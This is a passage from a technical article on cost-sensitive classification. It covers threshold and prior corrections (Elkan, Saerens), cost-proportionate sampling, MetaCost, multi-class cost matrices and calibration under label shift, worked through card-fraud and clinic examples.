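Theorem 1 assumes one fixed cost for every miss and another for every false alarm. The company's costs break this assumption, because approving a fraudulent payment loses the amount of that payment. Costs also vary in charity mailings. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) sets the cost of contacting a non-donor at $0.68 and the cost of missing a donor at the donation minus $0.68. The donation isn't known in advance, so it must be predicted too. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare*, a newsletter post about his work with Bianca Zadrozny, Elkan (2001) proposed learning one estimator for the probability and another for the cost, and using both to make the decision.

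Zadrozny, Langford and Abe (2003), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting*, built the costs into the training data instead. Each training case has a number c, the extra cost of getting it wrong, and cases come from a distribution D. Define a new distribution D̂ in which each case is c / E(c) times as common as in D, where E(c) is the average cost. For any classifier h,

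error rate of h under D̂ = E[c × 1(h is wrong)] / E(c)

with both averages on the right taken under D. The expression on the right is the expected cost of h divided by a constant that doesn't depend on h. The classifier with the fewest errors on D̂ is therefore the cheapest one on D. If every fraud has c = 9 and every legitimate payment c = 1, this reduces to Theorem 1 with a factor of 1/9.

To draw from D̂, they use rejection sampling. They choose a number Z at least as large as the largest c and keep each case with probability c / Z. Suppose the largest fraud in the company's record is $5,000. By the benefit table, missing it instead of catching it costs 5,000 + 20 = 5,020 dollars, so with Z = 5,020 the company always keeps this case. Wrongly refusing a legitimate $100 payment costs 20 + 2 = 22 dollars, so the company keeps about one such payment in 228. A single sample is small and discards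 most of the data, so they draw several, train a classifier on each and average the results. They call this method costing.

Duplicating cases in proportion to cost gives the same expected loss as rejection sampling but affects some learners differently. Rejection sampling keeps or drops each case independently, so the cases it keeps are independent draws from D̂, whereas duplicated cases are not. A decision tree keeps a leaf if enough cases support it. Fifty copies of one expensive fraud count as 50 cases, so the tree can grow a branch to fit that single payment.

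Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, tested how much these methods help on four real datasets and a synthetic one. They derived the cost of each case from how far the annotators agreed, an AI model's confidence rating, or the distance between a measurement and its cut-off. The table shows the percentage of the total possible cost that each method incurred on test data.

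| Method | Toxic comments | High blood pressure | Injured turkeys | Wild plants | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 1.76 | 14.83 | 4.16 | 10.39 | 0.50 |
| Loss weighted by cost | 1.79 | 14.46 | 3.55 | 11.08 | 0.40 |
| Costing | 2.34 | 14.48 | not run | not run | 0.78 |
| Elkan's threshold | 1.77 | 15.29 | 3.67 | 10.38 | 0.56 |

No method consistently beat plain training, and many of the differences are within the margins of error, which are 0.6 points for plain training on the turkey data and 0.9 on the blood pressure data. Weighting clearly helped only on the synthetic data, where the features almost determine the cost. But in these datasets the expensive cases are the clear-cut ones, which an ordinary classifier mostly gets right. I would not extend the null result to fraud, which is a harder test because a $5,000 fraud need not be easier to spot than a $50 one.

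### What case-by-case weights do to the raw output

Let c(x,1) be the weight on a positive with features x, and c(x,0) the weight on a negative with the same features. The minimisation that gave the effect of class weights applies to each x separately, so

q / (1 − q) = [c(x,1) / c(x,0)] × p / (1 − p)

The weight ratio has become a function of the features. With Elkan's benefits, c(x,1) is A + 20 and c(x,0) is 0.02A + 20.

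| Payment | c(x,1) | c(x,0) | Odds multiplied by | True posterior when q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 30 | 20.20 | 1.5 | 40% |
| $100 | 120 | 22 | 5.5 | 15.5% |
| $500 | 520 | 30 | 17.3 | 5.5% |
| $5,000 | 5,020 | 120 | 41.8 | 2.3% |

The last column contains the decision thresholds p*, so a cut-off of 0.5 on the raw output is right for every amount, which makes the method attractive. But no single constant turns these outputs back into probabilities, and they can rank payments differently from their fraud risk. A $100 payment with a 10 percent chance of fraud gets a raw output of 0.38, while a $500 payment with a 6 percent chance gets 0.53, so ranking by raw output puts the payment less likely to be fraudulent first.

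The company can still undo the weighting by dividing each payment's odds by that payment's ratio, because it knows the amount before it decides. The charity, however, weighted each donor by a donation it learned only afterwards, so its c(x,1) is the average weight among donors with those features, and the accuracy of its correction depends on how well it estimates that average.

With some cost-based losses, no correction can recover the true probability from the model's score. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) trains boosted trees directly on expected cost, with a fixed cost f for investigating a transfer and a loss of the full amount A for a missed fraud. If a transfer has fraud probability p and the model gives it a score s, the expected cost is s f + (1 − s)pA, which equals pA + s(f − pA). This is linear in s, so the best score is 1 if p is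 above f/A and 0 if it is below. A transfer just over this threshold therefore gets the same ideal score as a certain fraud.

### Reading the posterior from many weighted classifiers

A classifier's yes-or-no answer indicates on which side of a threshold the posterior lies, and changing the training weights moves the threshold, so classifiers trained at many weights bracket the posterior. Langford and Zadrozny (2005) built a method called probing on this idea in *Estimating Class Membership Probabilities using Classifier Learners*. The estimate for a case is the share of thresholds between 0 and 1 at which the classifiers call it positive. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, restates their guarantee that the mean squared error of the estimate is at most twice the classifiers' excess cost over the best possible classifiers, averaged over all thresholds. Because the bound uses an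 average, a few poor classifiers do limited damage if the rest are good.

The approach suits support vector machines, whose scores are not probabilities. *Sparse Learning and Class Probability Estimation with Weighted Support Vector Machines* (2023) gives positives a weight of 1 − π and negatives a weight of π, so the ideal classifier predicts positive exactly when p is above π. *Linear Algorithms for Robust and Scalable Nonparametric Multiclass Probability Estimation* (2022) estimates p as the midpoint between the two neighbouring values of π where the prediction changes. A payment classified as positive at π = 0.08 and negative at 0.09 gets an estimate of 8.5 percent. With values of π spaced 0.01 apart, the company would have to train 99 machines.

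Nalbantov and Ivanov (2019), in *A Note on Posterior Probability Estimation for Classifiers*, estimate the posterior for a single case by changing the class weights until the classifier's boundary passes through it. If that happens when frauds weigh 11 times as much as legitimate payments, the posterior probability of fraud is 1/(1 + 11), or 8.3 percent. They point out that boundaries from different weights can cross, which gives a case at the crossing point two different posteriors. They suggest forcing the estimates into a consistent order, or treating the two values as an upper and a lower bound.

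## Do the Saerens and Elkan corrections give the same answer?

The two corrections give the same answer when there are two classes and the class proportions are known, because Elkan's Theorem 2 and the Saerens formula are the same formula written in two ways. "The Elkan correction" is ambiguous, though, because Theorem 1 in the same paper changes the training data rather than the predicted probabilities.

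### Theorem 2 is the two-class Saerens formula

Let b be the share of positives in the training data and b′ their share in the target population, which the Saerens formula calls τ and π. With two classes, the Saerens formula is

p = (b′/b) q / [(b′/b) q + ((1 − b′)/(1 − b)) (1 − q)]

Now multiply the top and bottom by b(1 − b), which is not zero as long as the training data contain both classes. The numerator becomes b′(1 − b)q, and the denominator becomes

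b′(1 − b)q + b(1 − b′)(1 − q) = b′q − bb′q + b − bq − bb′ + bb′q

The two terms in bb′q cancel, leaving

p = b′(q − qb) / (b − qb + b′q − bb′)

This is Theorem 2, with q where Elkan writes p and p where he writes p′.

For the card company's payment, with q = 0.9, b = 0.5 and b′ = 0.01, the Saerens correction gives 0.018/0.216 and Elkan's Theorem 2 gives 0.0045/0.054. Both equal 0.0833, because multiplying the top and bottom of the Saerens fraction by b(1 − b) = 0.25 gives the Theorem 2 fraction.

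Margineantu (2000) reached the same rule a year before Elkan's paper, in *When Does Imbalanced Data Require Cost-Sensitive Learning?* He multiplied each class's posterior by the ratio of its new share to its old one and used the products directly in a minimum-cost rule. His derivation has no rescaling step because it assumes that the overall density of the features stays the same. That assumption fails here, since a raw output of 0.9 is 4.63 times as common in the balanced training set as in the population. For this payment, the products are 0.018 for fraud and 0.198 for legitimate, which add up to 0.216 rather than 1. Their ratio is 1 to 11, the correct odds, so the decision is right even though 0.018 is not the probability of fraud.

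Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, write the correction compactly by defining a ⊗ b as ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)), which multiplies the odds of a by the odds of b. The corrected probability is then q ⊗ (1 − b) ⊗ b′, or 0.9 ⊗ 0.5 ⊗ 0.01 for the payment above. Corrections can also be applied in sequence. Correcting from 50 percent fraud to 1 percent and then to 0.5 percent gives the same 4.3 percent probability as correcting directly to 0.5 percent.

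### What separates the two papers

| | Theorem 1 | Theorem 2 | Saerens formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How many negatives should the training set have, given the costs? | What is the probability at a new base rate? | What are the probabilities under new class proportions? |
| Acts on | Training data, before fitting | Outputs, after fitting | Outputs, after fitting |
| Number of classes | Two | Two | Any |
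| Inputs | Target threshold p* and the learner's own cut-off p0 | Old and new base rates | Old and new share of every class |
| Result | A decision | A probability | A probability for every class |
| Class proportions in the target population | Same as in the data as collected | Known | Known, or estimated from unlabelled cases |

Saerens and colleagues also tested their method on decisions, so the table separates decisions from probabilities too sharply. They trained a neural network on 500 artificial cases from each of two classes and applied it to test sets in which one class made up 10 percent of cases. Correcting the outputs with the true class proportions raised accuracy from 90.1 to 94.0 percent.

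Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so the cut-off on the corrected probability was 0.5, which is 0.9 on the raw output because w is 9. Elkan's threshold formula gives the same 0.9 for a population that really is balanced but where a false alarm counts 9 times as much as a miss. With two classes, a change in proportions and a change in how errors are weighted can therefore produce identical decisions. The probabilities still differ, since a case with q = 0.9 has a 50 percent chance of being positive in the 10 percent population and a 90 percent chance in the balanced one.

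### Three routes to the same decisions

Suppose again that a miss costs the company 9 and a false alarm costs 1, so the threshold on the true posterior is p* = 0.1. A model whose training multiplied the odds by w needs a cut-off on its raw output with odds of

w × p* / (1 − p*) = w/9

The company can train on its natural data, keep a ninth of the legitimate payments following Theorem 1, or balance the classes. The last three columns of the table give the raw outputs for payments with a 1, 8.3 or 50 percent chance of fraud.

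| Training data | Rows | w | Cut-off on q | q when p = 1% | q when p = 8.3% | q when p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.5 |
| Legitimate payments cut to a ninth | 12,000 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Balanced | 2,000 | 99 | 0.917 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

In every row the company approves the first two payments and refuses the third. Someone who prefers to work with probabilities can correct the balanced model's outputs and compare them with 0.1, which gives the same decisions as comparing the raw outputs with 0.917.

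The two corrections agree for ideal outputs, so the choice between the routes should depend on how well each model learns and how long training takes.

### Counting the costs twice

The threshold of 0.1 applies to the true posterior, and a common error is to apply it to the balanced model's raw output instead. A raw output of 0.1 has odds of 1/9, and dividing by 99 gives true odds of 1/891, or a probability of 0.11 percent. With this error, the company would refuse payments as if a miss cost 891 times as much as a false alarm.

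If the company applies a cut-off of 0.1 to the raw output of the four-valued classifier from the first section, it flags every payment with q of 0.5 or more. That is 14,428 payments, of which only 964 are frauds.

| Rule | Flagged | Frauds missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag when q ≥ 0.917 (correct) | 1,188 | 406 | 594 | 4,248 |
| Flag when q ≥ 0.1 | 14,428 | 36 | 13,464 | 13,788 |
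| Flag nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 9,000 |

With the double counting, using the classifier costs more than having none. The problem would not show up in recall, because the rule catches 96 percent of the frauds.

A milder version follows from Theorem 1. One person cuts the legitimate payments in the training set to a ninth to account for the costs, and another, who knows the costs but not how the training set was made, sets the cut-off to 0.1. The factor of 9 is then applied twice, giving 81, and the company flags any payment with more than a 1.2 percent chance of fraud. On the same record this costs 4,788.

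The costs can also end up having no effect on the decision. If the company trains on the reduced set, corrects the outputs and keeps the cut-off at 0.5, it approves a payment with a 30 percent chance of fraud, even though the expected cost is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 for approving it and 0.7 for refusing it.

MetaCost, a method Pedro Domingos published in 1999, builds the costs into the training labels. It estimates class probabilities for the training cases, relabels each case with the class that has the lowest expected cost, and trains a new classifier on the new labels. The final classifier should use its ordinary cut-off, because a threshold of 0.1 would count the costs twice. No value of w can turn its outputs back into fraud probabilities, since MetaCost labels a payment with an 11 percent chance of fraud and one with a 99 percent chance both as "fraud". As Autor and colleagues point out, the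 company would also have to retrain the classifier whenever the costs changed.

### When costs and class proportions both differ

Suppose the company trains on its full record, which is 1 percent fraud, and weights frauds by 9 because of the costs. It then uses the model on traffic with 0.5 percent fraud. The raw odds are too high for the new traffic by two factors:

- 9, from the cost weight
- 199/99, or about 2, from the change in the fraud rate

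If the company wants a probability, it must divide the odds by both factors, about 18.1 in total, and then compare the resulting probability with 0.1. If it only wants a decision, it can divide by 199/99 alone and keep the cut-off at 0.5, because the cost weight left in the odds already accounts for the unequal costs.

If a payment has a raw output of 0.6, the company refuses it because the output is above 0.5. Removing the factor for the fraud rate lowers the output to 0.43, so the company should approve the payment. Removing the cost weight as well gives a fraud probability of 0.077, which is below 0.1 and leads to the same decision.

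The result of the Saerens formula depends on the training share τ. Setting τ to the weighted share, 9,000/108,000 or 8.3 percent, gives the probability. Setting it to the unweighted share of rows leaves the costs in the score, which suits someone who wants to keep the cut-off at 0.5 but is a mistake for someone who wants a probability.

You can't tell from a weight alone why someone chose it. Autor and colleagues note that a weight of 99 on pneumonia cases could reflect the danger of missing the disease, its rarity in the training data, or both. If the card company balanced its classes with a weight of 99 and a miss costs 9 times as much as a false alarm, the decision should keep a factor of 9 and remove the remaining factor of 11. The cut-off for the balanced model is therefore odds of 11, or a probability of 0.917.

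Flores and colleagues deliberately adjust the output only for the new proportions and put the costs only in the threshold, c. They keep this separation in testing, where they weight each correctly labelled positive by π/π₀ and each correctly labelled negative by (c/(1 − c)) × (1 − π)/(1 − π₀), with π₀ the share of positives in the test data. On a balanced test set, with the company's costs and a fraud rate of 1 percent in use, these weights are 0.02 and 0.22, so a correctly approved payment counts 11 times as much as a caught fraud.

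They also point out that a decision at one threshold needs much less than a calibrated model. Each case's score only has to fall on the same side of the threshold as its true probability. If the company knows only that the fraud rate will be between 0.5 and 1 percent, the right cut-off on the balanced model's output is between 0.917 and 0.957, and errors outside that range do not affect its decisions.

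### Why class weights can't represent every cost matrix

With two classes there is only one way to be wrong about a case, so one weight per class is enough. With three classes there are six possible errors, and the cost may depend on which wrong label the patient gets. Suppose the clinic from the earlier example, which distinguishes healthy patients, a common disease and a rare one, has these costs:

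| | Truly healthy | Truly common disease | Truly rare disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose healthy | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Diagnose common disease | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Diagnose rare disease | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Sending a patient with the rare disease home costs 100, but misdiagnosing that patient with the common disease costs only 20, perhaps because the patient stays under observation and the doctors notice the mistake.

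The patient's corrected probabilities were 0.849 for healthy, 0.127 for the common disease and 0.024 for the rare one. The expected cost of each diagnosis is the sum of the costs in its row, each multiplied by the matching probability. The expected costs are 3.00 for healthy, 1.32 for the common disease and 4.88 for the rare disease, so the clinic should diagnose the common disease. With the raw outputs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, they would be 51.5, 10.2 and 2.5, and the clinic would diagnose the rare disease, which has the highest expected cost under the corrected probabilities.

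A classifier trained with class weights and no cost matrix predicts the class with the largest product of weight and true posterior. The older recipe sets each class's weight to the sum of its error costs, here 6, 10 and 120. The products are 5.1, 1.3 and 2.8, so the classifier predicts "healthy".

Zhou and Liu (2006), in *On Multi-Class Cost-Sensitive Learning*, showed why summing fails. By Theorem 1, the ratio of any two classes' weights should equal the ratio of the costs of mistaking each for the other. With three classes this gives three equations, and only some cost matrices, which Zhou and Liu call consistent, have weights that satisfy all of them. The clinic's matrix is consistent, with weights of 1, 5 and 20 for healthy, common and rare. The costs of mistakes are 1 and 5 between healthy and common, 5 and 100 between healthy and rare, and 5 and 20 between common and rare.

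These weights still give the wrong answer. The products are 0.85, 0.64 and 0.47, so the prediction is again healthy, which has more than twice the expected cost of the best diagnosis. According to Autor and colleagues, this happens because each ratio uses only the costs of one pair of classes from the matrix. The choice between healthy and common should also depend on the chance of the rare disease, because missing it costs 100 under one label and 20 under the other.

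No other weights would fix the method. Consider a second patient with no chance of the rare disease, an 87 percent chance of being healthy and a 13 percent chance of the common disease. The expected cost is 0.65 for a diagnosis of healthy and 0.87 for a diagnosis of the common disease, so healthy is the better diagnosis. For both patients, health is about 6.7 times as probable as the common disease. Class weights multiply that ratio by a fixed number, so any choice of weights puts the two diagnoses in the same order for both patients, and that order is wrong for one of them.

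Class weights work when the costs form what Margineantu calls a cost vector, as distinct from a cost matrix. A cost vector has one cost Lⱼ for each true class j, whatever the wrong label. The expected cost of predicting class i is then the sum of Lⱼpⱼ over all classes minus Lᵢpᵢ, so the class with the largest Lᵢpᵢ has the lowest expected cost. Setting the class weights to L reproduces that rule exactly.

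Weights can still help when they are only approximately right. Zhou and Liu trained C4.5 decision trees on 20 datasets with random cost matrices. For consistent matrices, summed weights lowered the average misclassification cost by about 7 percent compared with ignoring costs, and pairwise weights lowered it by 12 to 13 percent. For inconsistent matrices, they trained a separate weighted classifier for each pair of classes and let them vote, which lowered the cost by about 10 percent. They did not test the main alternative, a minimum-cost rule applied to the estimated probabilities.

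Margineantu did include that alternative, in a small experiment with five artificial classes whose proportions differed between training and test data. One method estimated probabilities, adjusted them for the new proportions and chose the class with the lowest expected cost. This method and a version of MetaCost both beat a decision tree trained with weights, for each of three cost matrices. Both estimated probabilities by averaging over many trees, which the weighted tree did not do, so some of the gain probably came from the averaging.

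Autor and colleagues proposed putting the whole matrix into the loss. Every label, right or wrong, earns a reward u that depends on the true class, and the ideal output for each label is its expected reward divided by the sum over all labels. For the clinic, let the reward be the amount a diagnosis saves compared with the worst one for that true class:

| | Truly healthy | Truly common disease | Truly rare disease |
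|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose healthy | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnose common disease | 4 | 5 | 80 |
| Diagnose rare disease | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The first patient's ideal outputs are then 0.34, 0.47 and 0.19, and the largest is correctly the common disease. The Saerens formula can't recover the posteriors from these outputs, because each output mixes several posteriors. Multiplying the outputs by the inverse of the reward matrix and rescaling to a sum of 1 recovers 0.849, 0.127 and 0.024. If the matrix has no inverse, different posteriors can give the same outputs, so the true probabilities can't be recovered. Class weights are the special case in which all rewards off the diagonal are zero, so multiplying by the inverse divides each output by its weight.

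Corrected posteriors avoid this, since one model works with any cost matrix and the clinic can revise its costs without retraining, but the posteriors have to be accurate. O'Brien, Gupta and Gray (2008), in *Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification from Probability Estimates*, gave naive Bayes a duplicated feature, as in the earlier card example, but with three classes. The resulting overconfidence caused no wrong decisions with equal costs but many with unequal costs, which moved the boundaries between the diagnoses to places where the probability errors changed the decision. They propose adjusting the boundaries on labelled validation data, by adding a constant to each row of the cost matrix and choosing the constants that give the lowest total cost. With two classes this amounts to tuning the threshold, which Elkan also recommended.

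## When does the correction recover the true probabilities?

The algebra so far has started from a raw output that is exactly right for the altered training data. Real classifiers learn from limited data, and the person who applies the correction may not know how someone else built the training set. Dividing the odds by w returns the true posterior of every case when three conditions hold:

1. Selection used the class label alone. How often a case enters the training set, and how much it weighs in the loss, depends on its class and not on its features.
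2. The model reports the training posterior. For every x, the raw output q equals the share of positives among training cases with those features, counting weights and copies.
3. The user knows w, or the class proportions in both the training data and the target population. Both classes must occur in the training data, because no factor can restore a class that the model never saw.

### Selection that depends on the features

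Suppose 10,000 of the company's 100,000 payments come from abroad, and 100 of these are fraudulent. Random deletion at β = 1/99 keeps about 100 of the 9,900 legitimate foreign payments. The model's output for the group is then 0.5, and the correction gives the true rate of 1 percent. Suppose instead that the company still keeps 1,000 legitimate payments in all, but its archive kept foreign ones at three times the average rate. The group then has 300 legitimate payments, and the model's output falls to 100/400 = 0.25. Dividing the odds by 99 gives 0.34 percent, about a third of the true rate.

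The company can correct this if it knows the rate at which it kept foreign payments, 1/33, because dividing by 33 gives 1 percent again. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, note that the Bayes derivation also holds when the sampling ratio varies with the features.

Studies can break the condition by accident. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a study that compares every liver cancer patient in a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The patients had to seek care, find the right specialist and get the right tests, so the two groups differ in more than the disease. Recruiting the comparison group from people who took the same test and did not have cancer would fix this, but the results would then hold only for health-conscious people with similar symptoms.

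Other researchers select on features deliberately. *The Analysis of Population-based Case Control Studies* (Scott, 2006) describes a study of meningitis in Auckland that included all of the roughly 250 sick children and a similar number of healthy ones. Within the sampled households, the researchers picked healthy children with probabilities from 0.70 for Pacific Islander infants to 0.04 for children over three who were neither Maori nor Pacific Islanders. On average they sampled sick children at 400 times the rate of healthy ones, but dividing every child's odds by 400 would give the wrong risk for both the Pacific Islander infants and the older children. Synthetic oversampling also breaks the condition, since the positives it creates may not resemble real ones.

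If only the class proportions change, the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. The AUC must then be the same in both populations, so a changed AUC rules out a pure change in proportions (*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, 2025). An unchanged AUC does not prove one, because different score distributions can have the same AUC. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, show that calibration measures are unaffected by class proportions if and only if they depend only on the within-class score distributions. One such measure is the mean squared error among positives alone. A company with labelled live traffic could compare this error, and the same error among negatives, with the values on held-out training data.

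### What the model must have learned

Elkan's Theorem 2 concerns true probabilities, so applying it to a learned classifier's output requires an extra premise. Elkan supplies this premise by using estimates "that we assume are correct" for the training base rate. According to Saerens and colleagues, the outputs estimate posteriors if training reaches the minimum of a suitable criterion, such as squared error. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, call the need for calibrated outputs a limiting assumption because modern neural networks do not meet it.

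The premise can fail in at least four ways.

The correction can fail if the training loss is not proper. The company's balanced training set has 270 frauds and 30 legitimate payments in the group that should receive an output of 0.9. If the model minimises the absolute error, an output of s gives the group a total loss of 270(1 − s) + 30s, which is lowest at s = 1. The correction leaves an output of 1 unchanged, although the group's true fraud rate is 8.3 percent.

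The correction may also fail if undersampling leaves too few data. For example, suppose a pattern of features occurs in 3 frauds and 99 legitimate payments, so its true fraud rate is 2.9 percent. Undersampling at 1/99 keeps one of the 99 legitimate payments on average. If it keeps exactly one, the model's output is 3/4 and the correction gives 2.9 percent. But there is a 37 percent chance that it keeps none. A flexible model is then trained on only the three frauds for this pattern and returns 1, which the correction again leaves unchanged.

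If training stops too early and the output for the group that should reach 0.9 is still only 0.8, the corrected probability is 3.9 percent. Training for too long causes a different problem in large neural networks, which can fit every training case whatever its weight.

Finally, the model may be too rigid to represent the posterior, as when the true log-odds are nonlinear in the features but the model is linear. The consequences are clearest in logistic regression, and they are serious enough to discuss separately below.

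The correction can help even when the learned model is imperfect. In the neural-network experiment by Saerens and colleagues, correcting with the true class proportions gave accuracy at least as high as the uncorrected outputs for all nine class mixes tested. Accuracy is a lenient test, though, because it depends only on which side of one cut-off each case falls.

### Using the wrong ratio

An error in the assumed base rate multiplies every case's corrected odds by the same factor. In the earlier example, where 0.5 percent of live traffic was fraud, correcting to 1 percent made every payment's odds about twice as high as they should have been.

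You can't estimate the population's base rate from the altered training set, so it has to come from elsewhere. King and Zeng suggest census data or a random sample that records only the outcome. In their own field, international relations, the base rate is easy to calculate. They list every pair of countries in each year since the Second World War, which gives 303,814 observations, 1,042 of them at war. A researcher who keeps all the wars and an equal number of peaceful observations has w = 302,772/1,042, or about 291.

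### Calibration is enough with two classes

A model can be calibrated on the training distribution even if cases with the same output have different posteriors. Calibration is therefore weaker than an exact posterior for every x, but people can check it, and it still gives a useful guarantee.

The proof treats the output as if it were the only feature. Let g₁(s) be the density of the output s among positives and g₀(s) its density among negatives. Selection by label doesn't change the features within a class, and the output is a function of the features, so g₁ and g₀ are the same in the training data and in the target population. With τ as the training share of positives, calibration and Bayes' rule give

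s / (1 − s) = [τ / (1 − τ)] × g₁(s) / g₀(s)

In the target population, where the share is π, the odds that a case with raw output s is positive are

[π / (1 − π)] × g₁(s) / g₀(s) = [s / (1 − s)] / w

These are the odds of the corrected output. The correction is strictly increasing, so two cases have the same corrected value exactly when they have the same raw value s. The proportion of positives among cases with a given corrected value therefore equals that value, so the corrected outputs are calibrated on the target population.

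The guarantee covers groups of cases with the same output. Suppose the company's 3,240 payments with a raw output of 0.9 are really two kinds of payment that the model can't tell apart:

| | Frauds | Legitimate, in training | Legitimate, in population | True posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 27 | 15 | 1,485 | 1.8% |
| Second kind | 243 | 15 | 1,485 | 14.1% |
| Together | 270 | 30 | 2,970 | 8.3% |

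The correction gives both kinds of payment a fraud probability of 8.3 percent. This is the correct average for the group, and it correctly forecasts how many frauds the group contains, but it is wrong for every individual payment.

*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) proves the result for scores grouped into bins. In its example, a classifier calibrated on the source data was visibly miscalibrated under new class proportions, and the correction brought it close to perfect calibration. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) uses the same structure to transfer a recalibration function. The best recalibration function for the target population is the best one for the training distribution followed by the prior correction, so a user can learn the recalibration function from labelled data from the training distribution and then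 compute the correction.

### With more classes, the whole vector must be calibrated

The proof extends to many classes if the "output" is the full vector of probabilities. For example, among training cases that receive the vector (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the three classes must occur in exactly those shares, so checking only the most probable class is not enough. This condition is called canonical calibration. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) uses it, together with linearly independent class distributions, as a sufficient condition for estimating new class proportions consistently.

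The clinic's patient has raw outputs of 0.5 for the rare disease, 0.3 for the common one and 0.2 for healthy. Suppose the correction factors are 0.1, 1 and 10, which are close in relative size to the clinic's own, and the true shares among training patients with these outputs are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The output for the top class is then exactly right, and the other two are off by 0.1.

- From the outputs, the corrected probability of the rare disease is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.3 + 2) = 0.021.
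- From the true shares, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2 + 3) = 0.015.

The estimate is 38 percent too high, although the model made no mistake about the rare disease. The factor of 10 in the denominator magnified its mistake about healthy patients.

Checking each class separately doesn't help either. The table shows six equal-sized groups of training patients, with the classes listed as rare, common, healthy.

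| Raw output | True shares in training | Rare disease after correction | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.57% | 0.49% |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.57% | 0.45% |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.38% | 0.45% |

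Each class is calibrated when checked on its own. For example, the patients with an output of 0.3 for the common disease are in the first and last rows, where the true shares are 0.2 and 0.4, an average of 0.3. The errors cancel before the correction but not after it, because the correction multiplies the two rows by different amounts. This can't happen with two classes, because one probability determines the other.

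### The correction preserves errors in the logit

On the logit scale the correction subtracts ln w, so the corrected logit has the same error as the raw logit. Suppose the company's model returns 0.9 where 0.75 was right. The odds are 9 instead of 3, three times too high. Dividing by w = 99 gives odds of 1/11 instead of 1/33, still three times too high, and the corrected probability is 0.083 instead of 0.029.

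Flores and colleagues make the same observation and add that the error in the probability may grow or shrink. Here it shrinks from 15 percentage points to about 5, but the estimate goes from 1.2 to 2.8 times the right value. Errors are dangerous when the output is near 1. If the model outputs 0.999 where 0.99 was right, the gap is 0.9 percentage points, which looks harmless on a calibration plot of the balanced data. After correction, the company would get an estimate of 91 percent for payments whose true fraud rate is 50 percent.

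Overconfidence also changes its character. Suppose every raw logit is 20 percent too large, so that logit(q) = 1.2 × (logit(p) + ln w). Subtracting ln w leaves

1.2 × logit(p) + 0.2 × ln w

Without resampling (w = 1), the second term would vanish, and the model's estimates would be too high above 50 percent and too low below it. With w = 99, the dividing point is 1 percent, because the raw output is 0.5 there. A payment with an 8.3 percent chance of fraud gets an estimate of 12.4 percent, and one with a 50 percent chance gets 71 percent, so the model overestimates the probability of fraud for nearly every payment that a fraud team would look at.

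### Logistic regression: only the intercept moves

For logistic regression the correction is a change of intercept, and a model that is right for the population is also right for every resampled version of it. If logit(p) = α + βx, where x stands for the features and β for their coefficients, the altered data follow

logit(q) = (α + ln w) + βx

This is another logistic regression with the same coefficients.

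Epidemiologists have relied on this for decades. A case-control study recruits people with a disease and people without it, then compares their histories. The sampling fixes who is ill and leaves the features random, whereas the model treats the features as fixed and illness as random, so an ordinary fit is not obviously valid. Anderson showed in 1972 that it is valid when the features are discrete, and *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* (Prentice and Pyke, 1979) extended the result. Researchers can analyse the data as if they had followed healthy people forward in time. The coefficients and their standard errors are valid, and only statements involving the intercept need correcting. Many epidemiologists want only odds ratios, which are e raised to the power of a coefficient, so they don't need to know w, but anyone who wants probabilities does.

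Economists reached the same correction separately. According to King and Zeng, economists credit it to Manski and Lerman, who credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden.

Even with a correct model, small samples cause trouble. King and Zeng show that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events, and that the error can matter with thousands of cases. For a model with one feature whose coefficient is held at 1, they approximate the bias in the intercept as

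(m − 0.5) / (n × m × (1 − m))

where n is the number of cases and m the share of positives. With 500 cases and 5 positives the bias is about −0.1, which makes the odds 9 percent too low. With the company's 100,000 payments it is negligible. The expression is zero for a balanced sample, but the other coefficients have biases of their own, which this special case leaves out.

### When the log-odds are not linear

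If no straight line fits the log-odds, each sampling ratio leads to a different line, and subtracting ln w doesn't make the lines agree. Fithian and Hastie illustrate this with an invented disease. Ten percent of people have a family history of it, and half of all people eat oatmeal, regardless of history. Oatmeal raises the risk for people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else. The model has one coefficient for oatmeal and one for history, so it can't represent an oatmeal effect that depends on history.

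The model gives oatmeal a coefficient of 1.4 (an odds ratio of about 4) when fitted to the whole population, but −0.83 (an odds ratio of 0.44) when fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Oatmeal therefore appears harmful in the first fit and protective in the second, even with unlimited data.

| Group | Share of people | True risk | Fit to the whole population | Balanced fit, then corrected |
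|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history, no oatmeal | 45% | 0.67% | 0.14% | 0.45% |
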